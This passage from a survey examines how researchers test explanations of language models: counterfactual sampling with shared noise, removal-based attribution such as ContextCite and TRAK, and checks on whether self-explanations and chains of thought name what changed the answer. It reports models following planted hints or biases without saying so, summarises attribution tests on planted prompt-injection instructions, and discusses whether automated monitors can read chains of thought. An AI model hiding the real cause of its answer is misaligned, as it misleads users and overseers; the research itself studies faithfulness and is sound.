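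Ravfogel and colleagues argue differently, from a model of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. If every token's score receives independent noise from the same distribution and the token with the highest total is chosen, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities when there are more than two tokens. This is a good reason to use Gumbel noise if one accepts Thurstone's model, but nothing about a language model's outputs requires that model.

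### Replaying the noise in language models

Chatzi, Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built the Gumbel-max sampler into two small models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They saved the state of the random number generator at each token so they could edit one word of a reply and replay the same noise for the rest. Setting the same seed is not enough if the edited part of the reply becomes part of the input, because the generator would restart and reuse the noise from the first word of the original reply for the first word after the edit.

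In one test, Llama wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a treasure island and ends up alone. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. With fresh noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, it stayed the same for longer, but then Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. The name seems irrelevant to the plot, but changing it shifted the probabilities enough to change the ending. Small changes add up over a long output. If each token had a 2% chance of changing, a 300-token reply would stay the same with probability 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%.

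They then replaced random words in replies to 2,000 user questions, twice per reply. For both models, the text after the edit was closer to the original when they replayed the noise than when they drew fresh noise. With Llama, they also tried the sampler that uses a single number per token. Replaying its noise kept the text closer to the original than fresh noise did, but not as close as replaying Gumbel noise did.

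Chatzi and colleagues also had the models invent census records. In Llama's records, men and women had the same median income. When the researchers switched each person's sex and reused the same random noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Over enough records, the average change in such a test would be the same however one linked the original and counterfactual draws, because it depends only on the income distributions before and after the switch. The share of people whose income changed does depend on how the draws are linked, so it is weaker evidence about the model.

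Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the text. They inferred noise that could have produced an existing sentence, then reused that noise with an altered version of the model. In one alteration, they used MEMIT, a method for editing a fact stored in a model's weights, to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome in GPT2-XL. Among the counterfactual versions of 75 sentences that had placed the museum in Paris, 54.6% placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. The edit also changed other details, such as one sentence in which the museum's founding date went from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope.

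They also tested the edits on continuations of Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the edited facts. MEMIT had the smallest side effects of the methods they tried, but its counterfactual text still differed from the original by 10–15%. An unedited model would have reproduced every sentence exactly under the same noise, so the differences show that the edits changed probabilities for unrelated text too. The size of the differences, however, depends partly on the choice of Gumbel noise.

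More recently, *Gumbel Machine* (2026) used recorded noise to generate counterfactual versions of student writing. Any running chatbot uses a particular sampler, so there is a fact about what that program would have written, and recording the noise arguably removes the need for a convention. As the table shows, though, that fact can depend on the order in which the software lists its vocabulary. A patient's lawyer might still care about it, but someone who wants to know how the network uses the leaflet probably would not.

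### The same starting noise for images

For an image generator that works by denoising, the usual way to make a counterfactual is to keep the starting noise and change the description. The user also has to replay any random noise that later steps add. For example, "a street in winter" might give a snowy street with a red car, and "a street in summer" might give a sunny street with a red car from the same noise. These two pictures are easier to compare than pictures of two unrelated streets. Any difference between them must come from the edit, since the unchanged description would have produced the same picture again.

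The pairing is still a convention. If the starting noise is independent from pixel to pixel, its mirror image is just as likely, so a researcher could instead pair each winter picture with the summer picture made from mirrored noise. Each description would produce the same distribution of pictures, but the summer counterpart of this winter street would be a different picture, perhaps without the car.

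### Whether greedy decoding removes the problem

A simpler option is to turn off the randomness with greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most likely token. Each prompt then has one output, so any change must come from the edit. This is the right test if the deployed system also uses greedy decoding.

Most chatbots, however, sample their outputs, so greedy decoding explains a different output from the one the user received. In the three-token example, greedy decoding gives A before the edit and C after it, so a user who received B learns nothing about B. Ravfogel and colleagues likewise criticize studies that decode greedily after changing a model, because the result is not a counterfactual of any particular observed text.

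Greedy decoding also distorts the size of an effect. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If an edit lowers the first token's probability from 0.51 to 0.49, the output switches to the second token. If the edit lowers it from 0.95 to 0.55, the output stays the same, although the second token has become nine times as likely. Turning off the randomness may also make the text worse, according to earlier work that Chatzi and colleagues cite.

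### What repeated runs can test

Evaluators can test how an edit shifts the distribution of outputs without assuming anything about shared noise, but they need repeated runs on the unchanged input as a baseline. In the three-token example, two independent runs on the original prompt differ with probability 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62, so the 0.71 chance of a difference after the edit is only 0.09 above the baseline.

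*Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) turns this into a statistical test. The researcher collects several replies to each prompt, then compares how similar the original replies are to one another with how similar they are to the new replies. A permutation test shuffles the data many times, as if the edit had made no difference, and counts how often the shuffled data produce a gap between the two as large as the real one. A later paper, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), separates the size of the shift from the p-value, which measures how unlikely a gap that large would be if the edit had no effect. Both matter, because with enough runs even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant.

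The method needs only the text of the replies, so it works on commercial models. But it compares replies by their embeddings, and the 2025 paper assumes that distances between embeddings match people's judgements of similarity. Like BERTScore, the test may miss a change in dose.

Comparing rates of disagreement can also miss a shift. Suppose a chatbot recommends tablets half the time and syrup half the time, and an edit makes it always recommend tablets. Two original replies disagree half the time, and so do an original reply and a new one. Counting the recommendations would reveal the change. More runs make the estimates more precise. If token A's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the estimated fall has a standard error of about 0.14 with 20 runs per prompt, so a researcher could easily measure a fall of 0.15 or 0.45. With 100 runs, the standard error is about 0.06.

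Repeated runs can also narrow down the answer to the pharmacist's question about one patient. Suppose the chatbot gives a wrong dose in 30% of runs with the leaflet and 10% without it. At most a third of the wrong answers could have stayed wrong without the leaflet, so the chance that this patient would have got the right dose without it is between 67% and 100%. If a single token with two possible values determined the dose, shared Gumbel noise would put the chance at 67% and independent draws at 90%. The pharmacist can defend the range with data, but any more exact figure depends on which sampler she assumes.

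## Tests that remove parts of the prompt or the training data

Researchers can test which passages in a prompt produced a reply by removing some of them and seeing what changes. If the model wrote a new reply each time, random sampling would also change the reply, making the effect of the removal harder to isolate. Most removal tests for text therefore keep the original reply and recalculate its probability under the shortened prompt. This measures the effect on the reply's exact wording, and it has the same drawbacks as using log-probability as a target quantity elsewhere.

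### Two scores for attributions to a prompt

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) studies attributions that score each sentence of a supplied text for its part in causing a model's statement. Causing a statement is different from supporting it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false as a result, the misread sentence should get a high score because it caused the statement, even though nothing in the prompt supports that statement.

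They grade attributions in two ways. The top-k log-probability drop is

drop = log p(R | full prompt) − log p(R | prompt without its k top-scoring sentences)

where R is the original reply. If R has a probability of 0.60 with the full prompt and 0.06 without the top-scoring sentence, the top-1 drop is log 10, or about 2.30. An attribution that put a less important sentence first might get log(0.60/0.50), or 0.18. This measure rewards an attribution for finding the k sentences whose joint removal hurts the reply most. It ignores their order within the top k, and all the scores below that.

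The linear datamodeling score (LDS) covers the whole list of scores. The researcher calculates it as follows:

1. Remove a random set of sentences and record the probability of R given those that remain.
2. Add up the attribution scores of the remaining sentences.
3. Repeat this for many random sets.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the sums and the probabilities.

For example, suppose three sentences score 5, 2 and 1. The remaining scores sum to 7 if only the third sentence is removed, 6 if only the second is, and 3 if only the first is. If the reply's probabilities after these removals are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.10, they are in the same order as the sums and the LDS is 1. If they are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.10, the LDS is 0.5. The LDS is higher when the scores better predict the effect of any removal, provided that the effects of separate sentences roughly add up.

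To score the sentences in a prompt, the method ContextCite removes each one with probability one half, records the reply's probability, and repeats this at least 32 times. It then fits a weighted sum to the log-odds of those probabilities, using a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. Few sentences usually matter, so 32 rounds were enough for a text of 98 sentences about Antarctica. On question answering and news summaries, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning, and leave-one-out, which removes one sentence at a time. Average attention weights did nearly as well with the model Llama-3-8B but poorly with Phi-3-mini.

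Some of these tests favour one method by design. Leave-one-out picks the sentence whose removal lowers the log-probability most, so no method can beat it on the top-1 drop. Planted instructions give a more independent check, because the researcher knows what should have caused the reply. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in articles and kept the cases where the attack worked. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 cases on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of a small handwritten set and 85% of a small set of computer-optimised attacks. In one apparent miss, it attributed the model's refusal to summarise an article to a sentence about a war protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text, so ContextCite was probably right.

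Causes that act through the model's own earlier words are harder to detect. If a reply reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the first sentence. An attribution for the second sentence may therefore assign no influence to the passage that supplied the birth year.

Both measures are still in use. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* treats the measured effects of removals as ground truth and learns how much to rely on each of the model's attention heads (the components that draw information from earlier tokens) to predict them. After training, the method scores a new reply in less time than the model takes to process the text once. But because it learns to predict the effects of removals, it inherits any flaws in removal as a test.

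### Inputs the model seldom meets

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the sentences around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" means John. A reply about Charlie's travels would become less probable partly because the last sentence is no longer about Charlie. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* hides text from the model's attention instead of deleting it, but this would probably leave the same problem.

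Deleting single words does more damage because it leaves broken sentences. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) replaces words instead. It swaps a random 30% of the tokens for predictions from RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words. If the probability of the target token falls, the method raises the importance of the swapped tokens and lowers that of the others. It repeats this until the model being explained still ranks the target among its top three candidates when the 70% of tokens that seem least important are replaced.

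Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on six models with about 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, all old and small by today's standards. Their comprehensiveness score also leaves the words in place. It sets random entries in each token's vector (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model) to zero, with more zeros for tokens that the attribution ranks highly. It then measures how much the next-token probabilities change. They report the logarithm of the result relative to random importance scores, so 0 means no better than random. On prompts that contain one of two related words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", and lead up to the other, ReAGent scored 5.40 and the runner-up, Integrated Gradients, scored 1.87. On biographies, ReAGent scored 1.98 and LIME scored 1.91. ReAGent had the best average in 17 of 18 comparisons.

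An appendix to the paper suggests that the natural replacements were not the reason for this. When Zhao and Shan used random words from the vocabulary instead of RoBERTa's guesses, comprehensiveness was higher on all six models. On the smallest GPT model, it was 5.58 with random words and 2.27 with RoBERTa's guesses. Sufficiency was also higher on four of the six. The main advantage of RoBERTa's guesses was speed, since the method stopped after a few hundred steps on average instead of several thousand.

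ReAGent used more natural inputs to produce its attributions but not to grade them. Grading with token vectors full of zeros may favour attributions made from similarly damaged text, because such a vector is at least as unusual an input for the model as a missing word. ReAGent's results therefore can't show whether natural replacements give more faithful attributions, especially as scores depend on the removal method.

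### Redundant causes

Even a perfectly natural removal can miss a cause if something else can take its place. Suppose sources A and B in a prompt both state a fact. The correct answer has a probability of 0.95 if the prompt contains either source or both, and 0.05 if it contains neither. Leave-one-out gives each source

0.95 − 0.95 = 0

because the other source is still there. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by adding the sources in every possible order and averaging how much each one raises the probability when it joins. If A comes first, it raises the probability by 0.90. If it comes second, it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore

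(0.90 + 0)/2 = 0.45

and B's is the same.

The Shapley values look better, but they leave out what a user most needs to know about these sources, which is that either one is enough. If the model needed both A and B to reach 0.95, and the probability stayed at 0.05 with only one, the Shapley values would be exactly the same:

| How the sources work | Leave-one-out score of each | Shapley value of each |
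|---|---|---|
| Either source is enough | 0 | 0.45 |
| The model needs both | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Leave-one-out separates the two cases, but it makes both A and B look irrelevant when either source is enough. A user who sees both kinds of score can tell which case applies. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, look for the missing information in the statistics of their fitted model, where correlations between passages can show that one substitutes for another.

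The two grading measures also work poorly for A and B. The top-1 drop is 0 whether an attribution puts A, B or the weather first. The top-2 drop works better because it is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, when the top two sources are A and B. Over the four possible combinations of A and B, the LDS is 0.82 for an attribution that scores them equally and 0.58 for one that credits only A. The LDS therefore ranks the better attribution higher, but no set of separate scores can reach 1, because two positive scores always add up to more than either alone, while the answer's probability is the same with one source as with both.

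The problem gets worse as more sentences repeat the same fact. If ten sentences state it, a random removal that drops each with probability one half will drop all ten only once in 1,024 times on average. A run of 32 removals would miss that case about 97% of the time, and ContextCite would then score all ten as unimportant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of problem when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding out a few removals to check whether the scores predict their effects, but those removals would almost certainly miss the case too.

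### Facts the model already knows

Sometimes the second source is the model's own weights. If a chatbot learned a drug's standard dose in training, removing the leaflet that states the dose may hardly affect its answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, deliberately created such overlaps by training existing language models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from that collection and three from another that they had kept out of the training. The dataset has 1,987 questions.

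The extra training raised accuracy without any passages from 42.2% to 76.6% for LLaMA3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B. Trinh and colleagues also tested the larger Qwen3-32B. On each model they ran ContextCite and three other attribution methods: AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out; TracLLM, which repeatedly splits the context and keeps the most influential parts; and TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal vectors for the reply with those for the context.

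Their metrics use the share of questions answered correctly instead of the probability of a reply. They apply two of them to the original model, before the extra training:

sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top k passages − accuracy with none) / gain

necessity = (accuracy with all passages − accuracy without the top k) / gain

The gain is the accuracy with all passages minus the accuracy with none. If accuracy is 40% with no passages, 80% with all six, 70% with only the top two and 60% with only the other four, sufficiency is 0.75 and necessity is 0.50. The base score is the square root of their product, 0.61.

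A consistency metric compares a method's rankings of the passages before and after the extra training, with most weight on the top places. Identical rankings score 1. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the base score and consistency, so a method needs both to do well. The results for Qwen3-32B with the top three passages were:

| Method | Sufficiency | Necessity | Base score | Consistency | Overall |
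|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| TokenShapley | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| AttriBoT | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| TracLLM | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

TracLLM's top three passages recovered the entire gain, but removing them lost less than half of it, so the other three passages must have supplied much of the same information. TracLLM had the best base score in seven of the nine combinations of model and k.

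Across all models and methods, consistency between the rankings before and after the extra training ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.32, so some of the rankings had little in common. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all depend on the reply's log-probability, also fell overall, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly.

Trinh and colleagues then adapted each method to label every passage as coming from the model's training texts or from the other collection. They used only questions that the model had learned to answer through the extra training. The best result was 0.52, compared with 0.50 for guessing. This is weaker evidence against the methods, because their designers built them to measure influence, not detect where a passage came from.

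Top-k drop and LDS cannot reveal the problem because they rely on the same operation as the attributions, which is removing parts of the prompt. If the dose is already stored in the chatbot's weights, removing the leaflet barely changes the answer's probability, and the attribution assigns the leaflet a score near zero. The attribution does well on the test because the two results agree, but it would do equally well for assigning a score near zero to an irrelevant page. In the earlier example, the leaflet corresponds to source A and the weights to source B, which no change to the prompt can remove.

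The measures ranked the methods differently. With Qwen3-8B, ContextCite had a higher LDS than TokenShapley on one question-answering dataset (0.96 against 0.56), but TokenShapley had a higher overall score with the top three passages (0.47 against 0.43). However, Trinh and colleagues measured LDS on general questions and news articles, but the overall score on cybersecurity questions, so the different material may explain part of the reversal.

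A model that has learned the answer through extra training may stop using the passage that contains it, and a faithful attribution should then change. The conclusion that attributions are unfaithful when the model already knows what the passages contain therefore goes too far, because it assumes that a passage that helped before the extra training must help equally afterwards. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had already described low scores for known facts as correct but potentially unintuitive, since their method measures what causes an answer rather than what supports it.

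The experiment shows that a near-zero score is ambiguous. The passage may be irrelevant, or it may support an answer that the model would have given without it. In the second case, a user who deletes the passage loses evidence needed to check the answer. A quick precaution is to remove all the passages at once. If the answer remains just as probable, low scores for individual passages are not evidence that those passages are irrelevant.

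### Removing training examples

A developer can remove a fact from the weights by retraining the model without the examples that taught the fact. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the LDS in this setting to grade attributions that score training examples. The steps are the same as for a prompt, except that the researcher draws random subsets of the training data, trains a new model on each, and records a chosen number from its output, such as its error on one test example. Park and colleagues argue that a good attribution should predict what would happen if the training data changed. Inspecting the top-ranked examples is a poor substitute, because a training image can resemble a test image without having influenced what the model does with it.

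Retraining takes a lot of computation. Park and colleagues train 100 to 500 models to estimate the LDS. Fitting attribution scores directly to retraining results gives accurate predictions but can require tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, uses only a handful of models and the gradients of their outputs (how each output would respond to small changes in the weights), and can match that accuracy 100 to 1,000 times faster. Redundancy is a problem here too, because two near-identical training photographs can replace each other, as A and B do.

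Results on image generators show that getting a good LDS doesn't require understanding the model. In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) applied TRAK to models that generate pictures by denoising. They used it to predict the training loss for a picture, which measures how badly the model estimates the noise added to it. Calculating gradients of that same loss, the obvious choice, gave an LDS of 15.5% for generated pictures on a small dataset. Zheng and colleagues then used the gradient of the squared size of the model's noise estimate, which ignores whether the estimate is right. They had no theoretical reason to expect this to work, but the LDS rose to 23.9%. A loss with a better theoretical basis, derived from a bound on the picture's probability, gave only 5.8%.

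The improvement also appeared in a more direct test, so it is unlikely to be only a quirk of the LDS. In that test, Zheng and colleagues retrained models without the top-ranked pictures and compared the new outputs with the old ones. They could not satisfactorily explain the improvement, but suggested that theories built on simplified assumptions may lead to worse attributions for neural networks. The higher LDS is still a rank correlation of only 0.24.

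*Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) criticises Zheng and colleagues' approach for treating the output of an image model as a single number. Its own method measures how far the model's predicted distribution shifts after retraining without certain examples, and it reports better results across several settings. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) had instead attributed individual denoising steps to training images, which allows different images to matter at different stages. These methods partly answer different questions, so a higher score for one doesn't make the others wrong. Researchers can check attributions more firmly when they customise an image model on a few pictures, because they know which examples the model learned from.

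### Heat maps over pictures

*What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced DAAM, a method that links each word of an image prompt to regions of the picture without removing any words. At each denoising step, the image generator Stable Diffusion uses attention weights to control how much each region draws on each word. DAAM enlarges these weights to the size of the picture and averages them over all attention heads and steps, which gives one heat map per word. For "a dog on a beach", the map for "dog" should be brightest over the dog.

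Tang and colleagues tested the maps for nouns by how well they picked out the corresponding objects in the picture, and asked people to rate maps for all kinds of words. Both tests measure plausibility, although they described them as evaluating correctness. An object's outline shows where the object is, but not what made the model draw it there. If the description were "a dog on a leash", the word "leash" alone might be enough to produce a dog, and the map for "dog" could still fit the dog's outline perfectly. The same gap appeared in the ERASER experiments on medical articles, where attention weights matched the annotators' markings but did no better than a random ranking in the removal test.

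The averaging may also hide differences between heads. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) uses scores for how strongly each head responds to a visual concept, so that heads need not all count equally in the map. The resulting maps could be sharper but still unfaithful.

A test of faithfulness has to change something the map identifies as a cause. The researcher could keep the same starting noise, block the attention between "dog" and the highlighted region, and generate the picture again. If this removed the dog, and blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere did not, the map would have identified part of what produced the dog. If the dog stayed, the cause might lie elsewhere, or another word such as "leash" might have been enough to keep it there.

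## Tests of whether a stated reason mentions what changed the output

Removal tests suit explanations that point to parts of the input. A self-explanation is prose, and its words may occur nowhere in the prompt, so there is often nothing to remove. Researchers instead change the prompt and read what the model then writes about its answer. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses a test of this kind, which rests on a short argument:

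1. A researcher changes the input, and the model's answer changes.
2. So the change influenced the answer.
3. The model's explanation of the new answer doesn't mention the change.
4. So the explanation is unfaithful.

### Inserted words

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version of this test that later work builds on. In one of its tasks, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit, and the second is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral". When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", it answered "contradiction" and explained that "A man is not a tall person". This explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue".

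One study trained T5-base, a small model by today's standards, to answer and explain in four set-ups. For each test example, the researchers tried up to 16 insertions from a second trained model and 16 random adjectives or adverbs. At least one insertion changed the answer in 57–67% of examples, depending on the dataset and set-up. In 31–59% of all examples, at least one insertion changed the answer and the explanation didn't mention it. An example counts towards that second range after a single failure in up to 32 tries, and more tries would find more failures, so the range isn't the share of explanations that are unfaithful.

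Atanasova and colleagues also built new inputs from the reasons in the explanations to test whether those reasons were enough to produce the same answer. On a task about which of two sentences defies common sense, 23–40% of explanations failed. The test needs hand-written rules for turning an explanation back into an input, and the researchers could not write such rules for their third dataset.

### Hints and biased examples

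Turpin and colleagues (2023) applied the argument to chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. According to *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023), Turpin and colleagues either gave the model worked examples whose answer was always (A) or added a line suggesting an answer. Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate a failure with the question of what 3! equals. Without a hint, the model works out 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. When the user suggests 3, the model writes "3! = 3" and never mentions the suggestion.

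Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used hints such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours (A). According to a LessWrong post, *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, models moved to the hinted option significantly more often than to other options, and often did not mention the hint. The usual score, which *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) also uses, covers only the questions where the hint appears to have worked:

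hint score = (switches to the hinted option whose explanation names the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

If 200 answers switch to the hinted option after a hint is added, and 60 of their explanations mention the hint, the score is 60/200, or 0.30. Random sampling can distort this score because some answers may switch even without the hint. If 50 answers also switch to that option in a second run without the hint, the hint probably caused only about 150 of the 200 switches, and the score for those could be as high as 60/150, or 0.40.

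The test also needs models that follow hints. The LessWrong post quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (the developer's report on the model), which says that the model used hints in the prompt much less often than its predecessors, and in some settings hardly at all. This made Anthropic's existing assessments less informative. A model that rarely uses hints leaves few cases to score, although the post disputes that hint tests have stopped working.

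When few edits change the answer, a test's score depends heavily on how it counts the unchanged answers. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a score equal to 1 minus the share of all examples in which the answer changed and the explanation didn't mention the edit. If 14 of 1,000 edits change the answer and none of those 14 explanations mentions the edit, the score is still 0.986. The paper therefore also reports how often explanations mention the edit when the answer changed, which would be zero here.

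*Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* also examines cases where the model kept its correct answer despite a misleading cue. These made up 67–76% of its cases, and many models failed to mention the cue in them. But a faithful explanation doesn't need to mention a cue that had no influence, so counting the omission as a fault would require showing that the cue at least shifted the answer's probability.

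### Weighing mentions by the size of the effect

A model can pass the insertion test every time by copying the whole input into its explanation. The test also treats a rise in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% as important if the answer changes, and a rise from 1% to 49% as irrelevant if it doesn't. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, fix both problems with a correlation:

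CCT = correlation(shift in the answer probabilities, whether the explanation mentions the insertion)

The Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) inserts words into the input and measures how well the shift in the model's answer probabilities correlates with whether its explanation mentions those words. The shift is the total variation distance between the probabilities before and after the insertion, and a mention counts as 1 and an omission as 0. Explanations that copy the whole input earn no credit, because they mention influential and irrelevant words equally often.

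*The Probabilities Also Matter* tested three Llama 2 models, which are now old. When the largest one answered first and explained afterwards, its explanations left out 24.1% of answer-changing insertions on common-sense questions and 29.3% on the sentence-pair task. The older test, which counts these omissions, therefore favours the common-sense explanations. But those explanations scored only 0.083 on the CCT, compared with 0.411 for the sentence pairs, probably because they repeated large parts of the question.

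In a much larger study, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, examined 75 models from 13 families and found a flaw in their own measure. Random insertions seldom matter. On the task about sentences that defy common sense, for example, only 1.4% changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B-Instruct. When influential insertions are this rare, the correlation punishes an unnecessary mention much more than an omission. A made-up comparison, which uses a simpler version of CCT that records only whether the answer changed, shows the result:

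| Explanations | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Score if 2% of insertions are influential | Score if 50% are influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30% | 2% | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Long | 90% | 50% | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The ranking reverses between the two score columns, even though the explanations are the same. Siegel and colleagues therefore ask each model for explanations of five lengths and plot how often it mentions influential words against how often it mentions others. The area under the curve, which they call F-AUROC, is 0.5 if mentions don't indicate which words were influential and 1 if they indicate it perfectly. Within each model family, larger models scored higher. Siegel and colleagues caution that on common-sense tasks, an accurate model's real reasons are probably also the ones people find convincing. The trend therefore may not extend to reasons that people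 would disapprove of.

### Edits to whole concepts

Tests with random adjectives also reveal little about what the model relied on in the original question. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead change meaningful parts of the question. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it still chose the woman in 70% of runs. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

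To measure this systematically, a second model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The researchers collect 50 responses to each version and calculate two numbers for every concept:

effect = average of D_KL(answers after the edit ‖ answers before the edit)

mention rate = share of explanations that credit the concept with influencing the answer

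D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is 0 when they are the same. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effects and mention rates across the concepts in a question. Because 50 responses give noisy estimates, Matton and colleagues fit one statistical model to the whole dataset, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

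One question describes a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asks which is generally incompetent. All the models nearly always chose "undetermined". The results for two of them were:

| Concept | GPT-3.5 effect | GPT-3.5 mention rate | GPT-4o effect | GPT-4o mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
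| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's faithfulness score was −0.34. Its explanations described the question as ambiguous, but the model often chose the man asking for help when the edit removed the men's wealth. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid judgements about social groups. GPT-3.5's explanations also did not reveal the effect of wealth, but it scored 0.72 because they correctly identified what the men were doing as an influence. A user worried about bias needs to see the individual rows as well as the score.

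Across 30 questions about social bias, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. Their 90% credible intervals overlap so much (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o) that the ranking is unreliable. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. For one patient, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs, which had a small effect. All three models are several generations old, but the method would work on newer ones because it needs only text output.

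### What an omission proves

The inference from step 1 to step 2 is sound if the researcher has ruled out chance, but the edit may have influenced the answer by adding a reason that was not there before. For example, "blue" played no part in the answer about the original suit. Matton and colleagues therefore object that the insertion test grades explanations of edited questions, and these grades may be weak evidence about explanations of the original ones. Their method partly avoids this problem by removing concepts already in the question.

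An edit can also change the output indirectly, by changing how much weight the model gives to other words. In an example from Siegel and colleagues' 2025 study, an older man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the model must decide whether he is outdoors. Inserting "greyish" before "building" moved Qwen 2.5 72B-Instruct from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment". The model explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. Siegel and colleagues call this explanation unfaithful, but the odd adjective may have made the model give more weight to the sweeping. The explanation would then give the reason for the new answer but omit the edit that made that reason matter more. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and assume, without testing, that it is rare. The explanation does not help a user who asks why the answer changed, though it may still help one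 who asks what supports the new answer.

Step 4 treats an omission as a false statement. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this is too strong, because it assumes that a model's internal computation can be read out as a step-by-step narrative. Any readable explanation leaves things out, and *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* calls not mentioning a hint "incompleteness". But an explanation that leaves out the one factor that decided the answer will mislead someone who relies on it, even if every sentence in it is true. Parcalabescu and Frank add that a model may not recognise the biasing feature and so could not report it. That would be a good defence against a charge of dishonesty, but the user still wouldn't know what caused the answer.

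Mentioning a hint doesn't prove that the model used it. A chain of thought that reads "The professor favours (A), but I will work it out myself" mentions the hint but denies its influence. A program that searches for the hint's words would pass this explanation whether or not the denial is true. The insertion tests have the same weakness, since they look for the inserted word and ignore the claims made about it.

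METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether someone reading a model's chain of thought could tell that the model had used a clue. In the tests described in its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), models received clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the chain almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the clue had been used. A chain of thought can therefore be informative even if it fails a strict test of faithfulness.

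This is compatible with the hint results, because a model doesn't need written reasoning to follow a professor's suggestion. It is most reassuring about complicated behaviour that a model has to work out in words, and much less so about a preference for female nurses, which can probably change an answer without any written steps.

### Whether these tests measure only consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank object more generally that all these tests compare outputs with other outputs without examining the model's internal computation. An answer and its explanation could agree even if the computations that produced them shared no weights. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that the tests measure self-consistency, which they regard as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

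The objection holds for explanations that describe a process, such as "I first worked out the rhyme", but it is weaker against claims about which parts of the input affected the output. If swapping two candidates' genders reliably changes which one the model picks, then gender influences its choice, whatever the internal mechanism. An explanation that denies this is wrong about the model, not merely inconsistent.

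Their alternative, CC-SHAP, compares how the model uses the prompt in the two tasks:

1. Calculate a Shapley value for each input token's contribution to the answer.
2. Do the same for each token of the explanation, and average the results.
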